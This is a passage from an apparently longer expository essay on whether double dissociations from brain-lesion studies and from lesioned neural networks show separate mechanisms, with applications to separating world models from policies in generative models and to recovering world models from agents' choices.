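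Suppose that a patient with temporal-lobe damage can no longer tell shapes apart by sight but can still do so by touch. The temporal lobes may be specifically visual, or they may handle both senses, with sight the more fragile of the two, like the complex maze. Researchers who disrupt healthy brains with magnetic pulses face the same problem. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* (2021) warns that one task may be less sensitive than another.

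Teuber's answer was to look for a second patient (B), with damage somewhere else, who can tell shapes apart by sight but not by touch. The original patient (A) has trouble telling shapes apart by sight, which suggests that this ability depends on a region that includes the site of A's injury. Since B can do it, the region probably doesn't extend to the site of B's injury. B's poor performance by touch is evidence against the idea that touch is merely sturdier than sight, because an injury mild enough to spare the fragile sense should also have spared the sturdy one. The best guess is then that the site of A's injury serves sight but not touch. The same reasoning with the patients exchanged suggests that the site of B's injury serves touch but not sight.

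*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (2023) gives a short proof of the central step, which it credits to Schmidt and Biafora. Suppose that both abilities depend on the amount $p$ of a single resource that the patient has left. Touch scores are $f(p)$ and sight scores are $g(p)$, and neither score ever falls as $p$ rises. If A does better than B at touch, then

$$f(p_A) > f(p_B) \;\Rightarrow\; p_A > p_B.$$

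But if B does better than A at sight, then

$$g(p_A) < g(p_B) \;\Rightarrow\; p_A < p_B.$$

They can't both be true, so no single resource of this kind explains the two patients. The proof holds no matter how much more fragile one task is than the other, because it assumes nothing else about the shapes of $f$ and $g$. It requires that each patient do better than the other on one task, and it doesn't apply to systems with two or more resources.

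### Two patients who could not read

The best-known application of this reasoning is to reading disorders. English has regular words such as "mint", which follow the usual spelling rules, and irregular words such as "pint", which break them. People can also read aloud strings they have never seen before, such as "slint".

The dual-route theory explains these abilities with two procedures. One looks up the pronunciation of the whole word in a mental dictionary, and the other converts letters to sounds by rule. Either procedure works for "mint". Only the dictionary works for "pint", because the rules would make it rhyme with "mint". "Slint" is not in any dictionary, so the reader has to use the rules.

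Patient KT, whom McCarthy and Warrington described in 1986, read regular words with almost normal accuracy and made no mistakes with non-words, but correctly read only 47% of common irregular words and 26% of rare ones. People with this disorder, surface dyslexia, tend to pronounce irregular words by the usual spelling rules, so that "yacht" rhymes with "matched".

Patient WB had nearly the opposite problem. Shillcock's *Cognitive Neuroscience of Language* reports that in Funnell's 1983 study, WB correctly read 93 out of 100 nouns but only 2 out of 20 non-words. WB often read a non-word as a similar-looking real word, such as "comb" for "cobe" or "spoon" for "ploon", and could name the letter h but not produce its sound. Funnell's count covers nouns in general, not irregular ones specifically, but someone who couldn't sound out "cobe" could hardly have read the 93 nouns by sounding them out.

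WB read real words well but failed at almost every non-word, whereas KT found non-words easier than irregular words. We could explain WB's results alone by supposing that non-words are harder because they are unfamiliar, but to explain KT's we would have to suppose that irregular words are harder. The dual-route theory accounts for both patients without assuming that either kind of word is harder. It holds that KT's injury damaged the dictionary route and WB's damaged the rules.

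Coltheart and colleagues later wrote a computer program with both routes. When they slowed down its access to the dictionary, it began mispronouncing irregular words, especially rare ones, but still read regular words and non-words normally. When they slowed down the rules, it read words correctly but had trouble with non-words. They could also easily make the program lose one ability completely while keeping the other perfect, which no known patient does. Davies accepts Coltheart's reply that this doesn't count against the theory. How cleanly an injury can remove one route depends on how the brain lays out the routes, which the theory doesn't specify.

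### What the inference assumes

Davies lists the further assumptions needed to infer the structure of a healthy mind from patients with brain damage. One is that the mind has components that work somewhat independently. Another is that damage can weaken or delete components but cannot add new ones, so the intact components carry on as before. A third is that all undamaged people share the same arrangement of components, although the components may work better in some people than in others.

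The assumption that damage only subtracts is controversial for brains. Patients can find new ways to do a task, which Davies allows for as long as they use components they already had. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* (2017) examined a patient, JB, with a selective loss of short-term memory, and concluded that the subtraction logic works at least for short-term memory of speech sounds. But *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) treats a double dissociation as a possible result of the brain reorganising itself after injury, improving one ability at the expense of another.

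An artificial network doesn't recover from damage unless somebody retrains it. An experimenter can freeze the weights, silence a chosen set of neurons and test the network immediately. An experimenter can also retrain the network to study recovery. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a word-reading network and retrained it to investigate whether recovery helps explain the dissociations in patients. Even without retraining, the surviving parts may not behave as they did before the damage. Their weights are the same, but they may receive inputs unlike any they received in training, and so produce outputs they never produced before.

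A shared arrangement of abilities is even easier to guarantee in networks. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* (2025) notes that no two patients have identical lesions, and nobody can check in enough detail for these arguments what a patient's brain was like before the injury. An experimenter can copy a network exactly, keep one copy intact for comparison, and lesion each of the others in a different place. This guarantee covers only copies, because two networks that start from different random weights may arrange the same abilities differently, even if they train on the same data.

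Dissociations are also easier to measure in a network than in a patient. Bates and colleagues complain that neuropsychologists often judge scores "high" or "low" by eye, without asking how likely the pattern was to arise by chance. A patient's scores may change from one day to the next, and healthy people also differ from each other. With a network, an experimenter can run tens of thousands of test items on the same lesioned copy and compare the result with the effects of many random lesions of the same size.

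None of this supports the assumption that the system has components. For a network that nobody designed in parts, we want to find out whether that assumption is true.

The inference also assumes that separate components occupy different locations. Coltheart observes that a mind could have separate components that all occupy the same tissue. Almost any injury would then affect all of them, so studying patients would reveal nothing about the components. Similarly, lesions to individual neurons in a neural network might impair both acting and predicting even if the two functions use different subspaces. An experimenter can remove a subspace from a network, which a surgeon cannot do in a brain, but has to know which subspace to remove.

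### An inference to the best explanation

Weiskrantz wrote in 1968 that a double dissociation is logically insufficient to establish separate modules, and he later called the inference "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that". Teuber, though, described double dissociation as "what is needed for conclusive proof", and critics have sometimes treated the whole field as relying on the rule that a double dissociation implies separate modules. They then refute the rule by building systems that show a double dissociation without having separate modules. Davies thinks the refutation is valid but that neuropsychologists hardly ever believed the rule.

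On Davies's account, neuropsychologists reason like other scientists, by listing possible explanations and choosing the best one. When theories were diagrams of boxes and arrows, the list was often very short. A diagram with a separate box for each task seemed able to explain the patients' deficits, unlike a diagram with one box for both. Working computer models have lengthened the list, so the choice now takes more argument. Davies uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between the likeliest explanation, given all the evidence, and the "loveliest", which would provide the most understanding if it were true.

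The likelihood part follows from Bayes' theorem. Let $T_2$ be a theory with two systems, $T_1$ a theory with one, and $D$ a double dissociation. Then

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}.$$

Davies illustrates this with a simplified brain that has only a left and a right side. If one system spread over the whole brain does both tasks, the chance of finding a double dissociation in two patients is 0.001. If there are two systems, there is a 50% chance that both are spread over the whole brain, in which case the chance of a double dissociation is still 0.001. Otherwise, each system occupies a different side, and the chance of a double dissociation is 0.1 if the patients' injuries are on different sides and zero if they are on the same side.

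For patients whose injuries are equally likely to be on the same or different sides, the two-system theory gives a probability of (0.001 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.0255, so the evidence multiplies the odds in favour of two systems by 25.5. If scans then show that the injuries are on different sides, the probability rises to (0.001 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.0505, and the multiplier to 50.5. But if the two systems are as likely to have swapped sides between the patients as not, knowing where the injuries are adds nothing, and the multiplier goes back to 25.5. Copies of one network have their parts in the same places, so the location of a lesion is always informative.

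These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a double dissociation can be strong evidence without being conclusive. If other evidence had made the two-system theory a hundred times less likely than its rival, multiplying its odds by 25.5 would still leave it about four times less likely.

### An agent that depends on its world model

Memory research has a precedent for the case where one ability depends on another. After surgery on both temporal lobes, patient HM could not form new long-term memories, but he could still repeat six digits in order or five in reverse. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. That theory could easily explain HM's case, since the surgery might have removed something that only long-term memory needs. It also predicted that nobody would have impaired short-term memory and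 normal long-term memory, because damage to the first should impair the second.

Warrington and Shallice described KF, who had a severe head injury. After hearing two digits, KF could recall only the first, but could learn new pairs of words normally. When Warrington first mentioned KF, Shallice replied that the case was "theoretically impossible". KF persuaded many researchers that information has a second route into long-term memory.

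A similar case challenged the prevailing theory of reading, which held that readers must convert print to sound before they can understand it. Patient GR read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman", which means that GR had understood some of each word's meaning without getting its sound right.

The planner view of a generative model resembles the old theory of memory: acting needs everything that prediction needs, plus a policy. If the world model and the policy are separate, lesions should have these effects:

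| Lesion | Predicting observations | Choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Worse | Worse |
| Policy | Unchanged | Worse |

Damage can impair acting without impairing prediction, but it shouldn't do the reverse. An undivided network could also produce this one-way pattern. If acting is the more fragile task, light damage anywhere in the network will impair only acting, and heavy damage will impair both.

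Acting is likely to be more fragile than predicting, because a plan can depend on many predictions. Suppose a network has to plan a 20-step route, and the plan works only if it predicts every step correctly. A lesion that reduces the accuracy of each prediction from 100% to 95% reduces the chance of a successful plan to $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, if the errors are independent. The predictions might still look intact on a rough test, so an experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that the lesion had damaged the policy.

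A network equivalent of KF would be a copy that predicts badly but acts as well as ever. Together with a copy that has the opposite problem, it would form a classic double dissociation, which is good evidence for separate parts. But it would also be evidence against the planner view, because an agent that acts just as well without its world model evidently wasn't relying on it. The original Network A would show this double dissociation, but the cautious version, whose steps depend on the floor number, would not, even though its parts are just as distinct.

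### Restoring a two-way test

One remedy is to vary the size of the lesions. Suppose an experimenter removes the policy from one copy of the route-planning network and slightly damages the world model of another. The copy without a policy still predicts with 100% accuracy but completes almost no routes. The other predicts with 95% accuracy and completes 36% of its routes. Each copy beats the other at one task, which is all that Schmidt and Biafora's proof requires. No single amount of remaining capacity could produce both results. This is not a classic double dissociation, because the second copy is worse than an intact network at both tasks.

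Another remedy is to test acting without relying on the network's own predictions. The experimenter could tell the network what each action would lead to and ask it to pick one. A network with a damaged world model should then choose well, while one with a damaged policy should still choose badly. He et al. ran a related test by comparing MuZero's learned model with the real rules of the pole-balancing game.

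A language model would have to receive the predictions as text, and it needs some knowledge of the world to understand them. The test therefore works only if the lesion spares that knowledge. The predictions also must not state which action is best, because the network would then only have to copy the answer.

A third possibility is to judge choices by the network's own beliefs and not by their results. Let $\hat P(o \mid h, a)$ be the probability that the network gives to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$ after history $h$, and let $U(o)$ be the value of that outcome for a goal stated in the instructions. The network chooses well if it picks

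$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_o \hat P(o \mid h, a)\, U(o),$$

even when $\hat P$ is wrong. Say that there is a prize behind the left-hand door, but a lesion makes the network predict that it is behind the right-hand one. If the network opens the right-hand door, it fails to get the prize but passes the test of choice. If a different lesion leaves it predicting correctly that the prize is on the left, and it opens the right-hand door anyway, then it passes the test of prediction and fails the test of choice. A planner with separate parts can therefore show a full double dissociation on these two measures, even though its agent depends on its world model.

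A badly damaged world model might predict the same outcome for every action, and then any choice would pass this test as the best one. The experimenter should therefore include only situations where the predicted outcomes differ in value. A network may also give one set of predictions when asked and use another when it acts, so it would fail the test even with both parts intact. For this reason, the experimenter needs to confirm that undamaged copies pass before interpreting the results from damaged ones.

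Some easier tests are less informative. An experimenter could ask the network to predict facts irrelevant to its goal, such as the colour of the corridor walls. If a lesion ruined those predictions but left the network's choices unchanged, this would show that some knowledge of the world is separate from the policy, but not that the knowledge the policy uses is separate. Testing the agent only on actions so familiar that they need no planning has the same weakness.

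On the simulator view, some predictions about the world depend on simulating agents, so experiments should test predictions about people separately from predictions about everything else. A network that can no longer simulate agents should fail to forecast a negotiation but still predict where a dropped ball will land.

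## The case against: systems that dissociate without separate parts

A double dissociation is good evidence for separate parts only if systems without separate parts rarely produce one. Critics of this inference have tested this by damaging systems they already understood, such as small neural networks and an electrical circuit, and checking whether the usual reasoning gave the right answer. The reasoning often failed, though some of the failures are easier to guard against than others.

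### One resource, two opposite deficits

Suppose a network uses one undivided mechanism both to choose actions and to predict observations, and let $p$ be the percentage of it that survives a lesion. Predictions get steadily worse as the mechanism shrinks, so let the prediction score be $p$. Choices suffer less at first, because the network only has to rank the best action above the others, and small errors rarely change the ranking. Once the errors are as large as the differences between actions, choices get worse quickly. Let the choice score be $3.5p - 120$, with a maximum of 100 and a minimum of 0.

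| | Mechanism left | Choosing | Predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A (mild damage) | 60% | 90 | 60 |
| Copy B (severe damage) | 40% | 20 | 40 |

Copy A is much better at choosing than at predicting, and Copy B is twice as good at predicting as at choosing. Both have lost pieces of the same mechanism, and B has lost more. An experimenter who looked only at each copy's own two scores might conclude instead that A had lost part of its world model and B part of its agent. Neuropsychologists call such a misleading dissociation a resource artefact. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, says that damaged neural networks produce it rather easily.

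The artefact is obvious if we compare the copies on each task, because A beats B at both. If A had instead scored 90 for choosing and 40 for predicting, while B scored 20 and 60, Schmidt and Biafora's proof would rule out a single resource, as long as having more of it never worsens performance.

Comparing the copies also avoids the problem that scores depend on how hard each test is. An easier prediction test might raise the scores of 60 and 40 to 95 and 85. A would then no longer seem worse at predicting than at choosing, but it would still be ahead of B on both tests.

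### When more of a resource does harm

The condition that more never hurts can fail. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, describe a network that draws either a loop or a spiral. It repeatedly computes

$$x_{n+1} = \lambda\, x_n (1 - x_{n-1})$$

and plots each value against the one before. The number $\lambda$ measures the amount of feedback in the network. If it is a little below 2, the points spiral in towards a resting place, and if it is a little above 2, they go round in a loop. The network can draw spirals with $\lambda$ set to 1.95 and loops with $\lambda$ set to 2.05. Ganis and Chater spread each step of the calculation over a whole group of units, so that no single unit mattered much.

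If a lesion removes mostly excitatory connections and reduces the feedback by 5%, the loop setting falls from 2.05 to about 1.95. The network then draws a spiral when it should draw a loop, but it can still draw spirals. A lesion that removes mostly inhibitory connections might instead raise the feedback by 5%. This raises the spiral setting to about 2.05, and the network can draw only loops.

One number explains this double dissociation, which a single resource was supposed to be unable to produce. The proof doesn't apply here because extra feedback helps with loops but interferes with spirals. Researchers could similarly mistake one mechanism in a generative model for two if some global setting switched it between acting and predicting. Ganis and Chater suggest testing whether a system can do both tasks at once. Their network can't, because its feedback can have only one value at a time.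 They admit that such tests can be hard to interpret. For example, nobody can draw a loop and a spiral with the same hand at the same time, however the brain is organized.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test in 1988, which they called reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define it as a combination of two findings. Between some pair of conditions, the scores on both tasks change in the same direction. Between some pair, which may include one of the same conditions, they change in opposite directions. Three lesioned copies of a network are enough:

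| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy C | 30 | 30 |
| Copy D | 60 | 70 |
| Copy E | 90 | 50 |

Both scores rise from C to D. From D to E, the score on Task 1 goes on rising but the score on Task 2 falls. Suppose that both scores depend on one quantity, so that $t_1 = g_1(p)$ and $t_2 = g_2(p)$, and that each function only ever rises or only ever falls. Then

$$t_2 = g_2\big(g_1^{-1}(t_1)\big),$$

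which also only ever rises or only ever falls. The three copies don't fit any such curve, so a single quantity of this kind cannot explain them, even one that helps with one task and interferes with the other. Copies D and E on their own would not have been enough, because they could differ in the same way as the two damaged drawing networks.

Reversed association still depends on the assumption that neither score changes direction, and the drawing network can violate it. If heavy damage reduces the feedback by 40%, the two settings become 1.17 and 1.23. Below 1.25 the values settle without circling, so the network can draw neither figure. Compared with the intact network, it has lost both abilities, while the two mildly damaged networks have opposite deficits. This pattern is a reversed association, even though only the feedback varies.

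Kadlec and van Rooij also point out that two processes can produce a reversed association even if the first completely determines the second, contrary to Dunn and Kirsner's claim that the processes must be independent. In their counter-example, performance on one task is $p_1 + p_2$, where $p_2 = -p_1^2$. Suppose the other task depends on $p_1$ alone. As $p_1$ goes from 0.2 to 0.5, both scores improve, the first from 0.16 to 0.25. As $p_1$ goes on to 0.9, the second score keeps improving but the first drops to 0.09. The two processes are not separately modifiable, because any change to the first also changes the second. Even a reversed association that meets all the assumptions therefore shows only that there is more than one process.

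### Plaut's reading network

The best-known network in this dispute is a model of deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people misread a word as another with a related meaning, such as "tree" for "forest". Plaut and Shallice built the network, and Plaut (1995) analysed it in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. Two patients with reading disorders had shown opposite patterns. CAV correctly read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so the simple resource artefact does not explain the difference.

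The network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with a layer of ten hidden units between each group and the next. It also had "clean-up" units, connected in a loop with the meaning units, which moved a roughly correct meaning closer to the word's exact one. Plaut and Shallice trained it on 40 words and gave the concrete words more features than the abstract ones.

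Cutting connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly damaged the reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly damaged the reading of concrete words. This happened because concrete words have many features, which the clean-up units can often use to recover the word from a poor initial output. Abstract words have few features, so reading them depends more on a good initial output. McClelland and Lupyan note in *Commentary on Thomas* that someone using standard neuropsychological reasoning would infer separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

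Plaut used the phrase "without modularity" to oppose the theory that the mind consists of sealed-off components, each dedicated to one cognitive function. The network's layers had different jobs, but no component was dedicated to concrete words or to abstract words, since every word used both the direct connections and the clean-up units.

We could misinterpret a generative model in the same way. Suppose one lesion mainly impairs its choices and another mainly impairs its predictions. The first might have damaged a mechanism for tracking instructions, and the second a mechanism for recalling details from earlier in the record. Choosing and predicting could both rely on both mechanisms to different degrees, without either mechanism being an agent or a world model.

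The effects of damage also vary a lot around the average. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, note that random damage to either set of connections in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. They tried to reproduce this in a simpler network with only letter units, meaning units and two sets of connections. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most copies became worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage some became worse at concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired only concrete words, so the two sets of connections had partly specialised even in this simple network.

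Plaut concluded that single-patient studies are risky, because lesions of the same size can have different effects. Juola and Plunkett make a similar argument in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, which they explain as the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions impair two tasks equally on average, but the gap between the two scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 23 will favour the first task by more than 20 points, and about 23 will favour the second by more than 20. Anyone who reported only the most striking case from each tail would seem to have found a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists are more likely to write about unusual cases, but people who lesion artificial networks can avoid this problem by reporting the whole distribution.

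### Do the dissociations survive in larger networks?

Bullinaria and Chater suspected that many of the double dissociations in undivided networks arose because the networks were too small. They had found some of these dissociations themselves. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993), they trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy strings of eight binary digits, but to flip the last three digits if the first four were all ones or all zeros. This gave 224 regular strings and 32 exceptional ones.

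Removing one connection made the network fail on half of the exceptional strings and 0.4% of the regular ones. Removing a different connection made it fail on 41.5% of the regular strings and none of the exceptional ones. The network was so small that single connections could have large and arbitrary effects, which may explain why these results look like damage to separate rule and exception modules. Bullinaria describes individual units in such networks as acting like modules themselves.

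When Bullinaria and Chater moved to larger networks in 1995, only single dissociations remained. They tried removing hidden units or connections, shrinking all the weights, and adding random noise to the weights. In every case, the exceptions were more fragile than the regular items.

In Bullinaria's explanation, regular items call for similar changes to the weights during training, so training on one helps with the others, while exceptions call for changes that partly cancel. The trained network therefore gets regular items right by a larger margin. Suppose an output unit needs a total input of at least 2.2 to count as correct, and it receives 8 for a regular item and 4 for an exception. Damage that halves every input leaves 4 and 2, so the network fails only on the exception. No uniform reduction could make it fail on the regular item first, because the regular item always keeps twice as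 much input.

This argument holds only if each connection contributes a small share of the total. Bullinaria measured these shares in networks with 10 inputs and 10 outputs. With 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total because other contributions cancelled them, so removing one could change the output drastically. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions were that large. Bullinaria estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid small-scale artefacts.

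Today's language models are vastly larger than any of these networks, but their size may not prevent lesion experiments from giving misleading results. Ganis and Chater quote two conditions from Shallice for a convincing counterexample to the double dissociation inference. Each neuron should have little influence on the output, and the lesion should not depend on a complicated procedure for choosing neurons to produce the dissociation. Lesion studies now often search for the neurons that matter most for a task and then remove them. This search could find a few unusually influential neurons in a network that otherwise spreads its work across many, so experimenters need to test the lesion on tasks and examples not used in the search.

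Bullinaria later found an exception to the 1995 result. A network learns common items in its training data faster and loses them later when damaged, so an irregular item that is common enough can withstand more damage than a regular one. According to Bullinaria, this explains why Marchman (1993) found that regular verbs were more fragile in a network that learned English past tenses. Marchman had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones.

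Bullinaria trained networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When the irregular items were roughly 30 times as frequent as the regular ones, light damage mostly destroyed the regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed the irregular ones. With only one kind of damage, this pattern would be another resource artefact. But removing hidden units and removing connections affected the two kinds of item at different rates, so the two kinds of damage could not be placed on a single scale of severity. Bullinaria chose amounts of each that produced a genuine crossover in a fully distributed network.

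This took careful balancing, but frequency and regularity are also linked in real language. Irregular words tend to be common, because people forget or regularise the rare ones. Records of behaviour may have similar imbalances. A transcript could contain far more words of tool output than of the assistant's decisions, and the tool output might follow stricter patterns. A lesion that spared one and destroyed the other could then reflect how often each appeared in training and how regular it was. Experimenters can reduce this risk by comparing actions and observations that are equally common and equally predictable.

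Bullinaria thinks Plaut's result is compatible with all this. Plaut's two lesion sites contributed to the two kinds of word to different degrees, so the opposite effects of damaging them are unsurprising. In Bullinaria's view, the only disagreement is over whether to call the sites modules. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is innate, hard-wired and closed to information from the rest of the mind, but Coltheart's modules need not have any of these properties. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word.

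The dispute is easier to settle if we ask what each site was a separate mechanism for. The sites were separate mechanisms for making a first guess at a meaning and for cleaning it up, but not for concrete and abstract words, since both kinds of word used both sites. The lesions revealed a real division in the network, but the experimenters' categories of word were the wrong names for it. This doesn't explain the variation Plaut reported among lesions of equal size, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. Some of that variation may be a small-scale artefact, though, because each hidden layer had only ten units.

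### A circuit whose real parts stay hidden

The inference can also fail in a system that does have separate parts. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, lesioned a flip-flop, an electrical circuit that stores one bit of a computer's memory. The circuit receives a stream of a's and b's and can do two tasks. In "repetition", it copies each letter as it arrives. In "rehearsal", it holds one letter and ignores the rest. A control signal switches between the tasks.

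Chater and Ganis cut each wire in the circuit in turn and broke each of the seven components in various ways. Five lesions destroyed only repetition, nine destroyed only rehearsal, and sixteen destroyed both. The obvious explanation is that the circuit has one module for repetition, another for rehearsal and a third that selects between them, and that damage to the third destroys both abilities.

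The circuit actually has none of these. It consists of two AND gates, which give a signal only when both inputs are on, two OR gates, which need only one input on, and three NOT gates, which reverse a signal. The AND gates let new letters in when the control signal is on. The OR gates feed back into each other, forming a loop that stores the current letter. Both tasks need both stages, because even a repeated letter passes through the loop, and the circuit has to let a letter in before it can rehearse it.

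Faults in neighbouring gates with much the same job can cause opposite deficits. If the gate that lets in a b starts to ignore the control signal, repetition is unaffected because the signal is on anyway, but during rehearsal the next b in the stream replaces the stored letter. If the gate that lets in an a stops working instead, the circuit can still hold a letter during rehearsal, but during repetition it switches to b when the first b arrives and never switches back.

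The best simple description of the circuit is a gate followed by a store. Chater and Ganis point out that the standard inference from the double dissociation would lead us to reject this description, since damage to either stage should impair both tasks.

They blame the assumption that one number can describe a component's health. An AND gate has two inputs, so damage could turn it into any of 16 two-input gates. Two broken gates might give the right output equally often but affect the circuit in completely different ways. Experimenters who lesion neural networks face a version of this problem when they choose an ablation method. A dissociation that appears with only one method may reflect that method more than how functions are divided within the network.

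Chater gives a more familiar example in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* One athlete has blisters from throwing the javelin too much, and another has blisters from putting the shot. If the two events press on different parts of the hand, the first athlete can still put the shot and the second can still throw the javelin. Both events use almost the whole body, and the hand in particular, with small differences in where the pressure falls. But if we couldn't see the athletes' bodies, we might infer that they had one motor system for javelins and another for shots.

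Back-up strategies can also make two abilities dissociate even though both normally use the same parts. An uninjured right-handed person uses the legs and the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If the right hand is injured, the person can't write properly but can pick fruit with the left. If the legs are injured, the person can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit.

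### Which architectures can deficits tell apart?

Neuropsychologists also disagree about double dissociations. Shallice thinks they are especially important, while Caramazza thinks that finding two abilities impaired together is just as informative. In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour treats this dispute as a problem about which architectures researchers can tell apart from patterns of deficit.

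One way to approach the question is to list every pattern that an architecture could produce. Suppose that damaging a part makes it stop working altogether, and that each lesion damages only one part:

| Architecture | Only choosing lost | Only predicting lost | Both lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided part | No | No | Yes |
| Choosing needs the world model as well as a policy | Yes | No | Yes |
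| Two entirely separate parts | Yes | Yes | No |
| A shared part, plus a small special part for each task | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Finding both selective deficits rules out the first two architectures but doesn't distinguish the last two. If lesions can damage several parts at once, entirely separate parts can also produce all three patterns. Chater's example of the last architecture is digestion. One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. People digest both foods with the same system, though a few of the chemical details differ. Chater notes that the double dissociation would be complete however small the special parts were.

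Caramazza's emphasis on joint impairments is useful here because architectures that produce the same patterns of impairment can produce them at different rates. If the shared part, which both abilities depend on, makes up 98% of a network and each specialized part makes up 1%, about 98 out of 100 small random lesions will hit the shared part. If the network instead consists of two separate halves, small lesions will rarely impair both abilities. An experimenter can estimate these rates by lesioning many copies of a network at random.

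The table also shows how dissociations can be useful without proving that a system has modules. If an architecture cannot produce a deficit, one clear case of that deficit is enough to reject the architecture, provided that the assumptions about damage are right. Chater argues that even a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of model fail to reproduce it. His example is WB, a patient who could read real words but almost no non-words. After damage, Bullinaria's networks that read every word by one route mispronounced irregular words according to the usual rules, as KT did, but they did not develop problems like WB's. This is evidence against those networks as models of reading, but it doesn't establish that people have a mental dictionary and a separate set of rules, because other arrangements could also explain WB's deficit.

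The same approach would work for generative models. An experimenter could train two networks on the same records of behaviour, one with separate parts for the policy and the world model, and one that uses all its units for both. Lesioning many copies of each would show which deficits each arrangement tends to produce, and how often. The experimenter could then apply the same lesions to a network whose arrangement is unknown and see which of the two its deficits resemble, if either.

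## What behaviour alone can establish

Lesions and edits require access to a network's internals, but giving a network tasks and watching what it does can still show that a world model is recoverable. For some agents, a theorem guarantees that one is. Behaviour alone can't show that a network has separate mechanisms, because Networks A and B behave identically even though only one of them has separate places for the habit and the floor.

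### Recovering a world model from choices

If a network predicts observations, anyone can recover its world model by appending an action to its input and reading the prediction. An agent that outputs only actions makes no such predictions, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that its choices are enough to recover a world model if the agent is good at a wide enough range of goals.

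The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability $P$ that a given action leads from one given state to another never changes. The agent always knows which state it is in, has at least two actions, and never acts at random.

The agent receives a goal and responds with actions. The simplest goals are to reach a state or perform an action now, at the next step or eventually. An experimenter can chain these into a sequence, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or join several sequences with "or", so that completing any of them counts as success. The depth of a goal is the number of items in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any policy could have.

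The agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose an action works half the time ($P = 0.5$), and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate ($\delta = 0.1$) on goals up to depth 51. The error is then at most $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.105, so the estimate will lie between 0.395 and 0.605. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would require the same success rate on goals more than 5,000 items deep. Depth can make up for a lack of skill, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate guarantees the same error of 0.105 if it does so on goals up to depth 451.

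The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $P$ is 0.01, the error bound for the agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$ is 0.021, about twice $P$. The agent might therefore act as though the event never happened. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited skill or short goals need only learn the more common transitions.

### How either-or goals work

To see how the method extracts a probability, take the corridor again, where steps succeed with probability 0.8. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals:

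- Step right now. Then, in 25 attempts to step right from the third square, succeed at most $k$ times.
- Step left now. Then, in 25 attempts to step right from the third square, succeed more than $k$ times.

The first step shows which goal the agent has chosen. Each attempt adds two items to the sequence, one for reaching the square and stepping right and one for the result, so 25 attempts give a depth of $2 \times 25 + 1 = 51$.

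The number of successes follows a binomial distribution. When $k$ is 19, the agent has a 62% chance of succeeding more than 19 times, so an optimal agent steps left. When $k$ is 20, it has a 58% chance of succeeding 20 times or fewer, so it steps right. The switch at 20 gives an estimate of 20/25, or 0.8. The experimenter needs to see only the agent's first step for each value of $k$, not the 25 attempts.

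A less capable agent can get some of these choices wrong. If $\delta$ is 0.3, the agent may still step left when $k$ is 20, because a 42% chance of success is more than 70% of the best available chance. It would then switch at 21, giving an estimate of 0.84.

Richens and colleagues also proved that a world model cannot be recovered from the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to light a lamp. An agent that wants the lamp on can press either one and be optimal, whether the chance is 1% or 99%. Its choice shows at most that one button is no worse than the other, not how likely either is to work. An agent with a longer goal can use its first action to bet on later events, but an agent with a one-step goal needs its only action to produce the result.

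The team tested a simplified version of the method on agents given between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions. Using goals with a maximum depth setting of 50, they recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents had explicit world models and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent known to have one, but it did not test how well the method works on agents trained without one.

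### Random agents and hidden states

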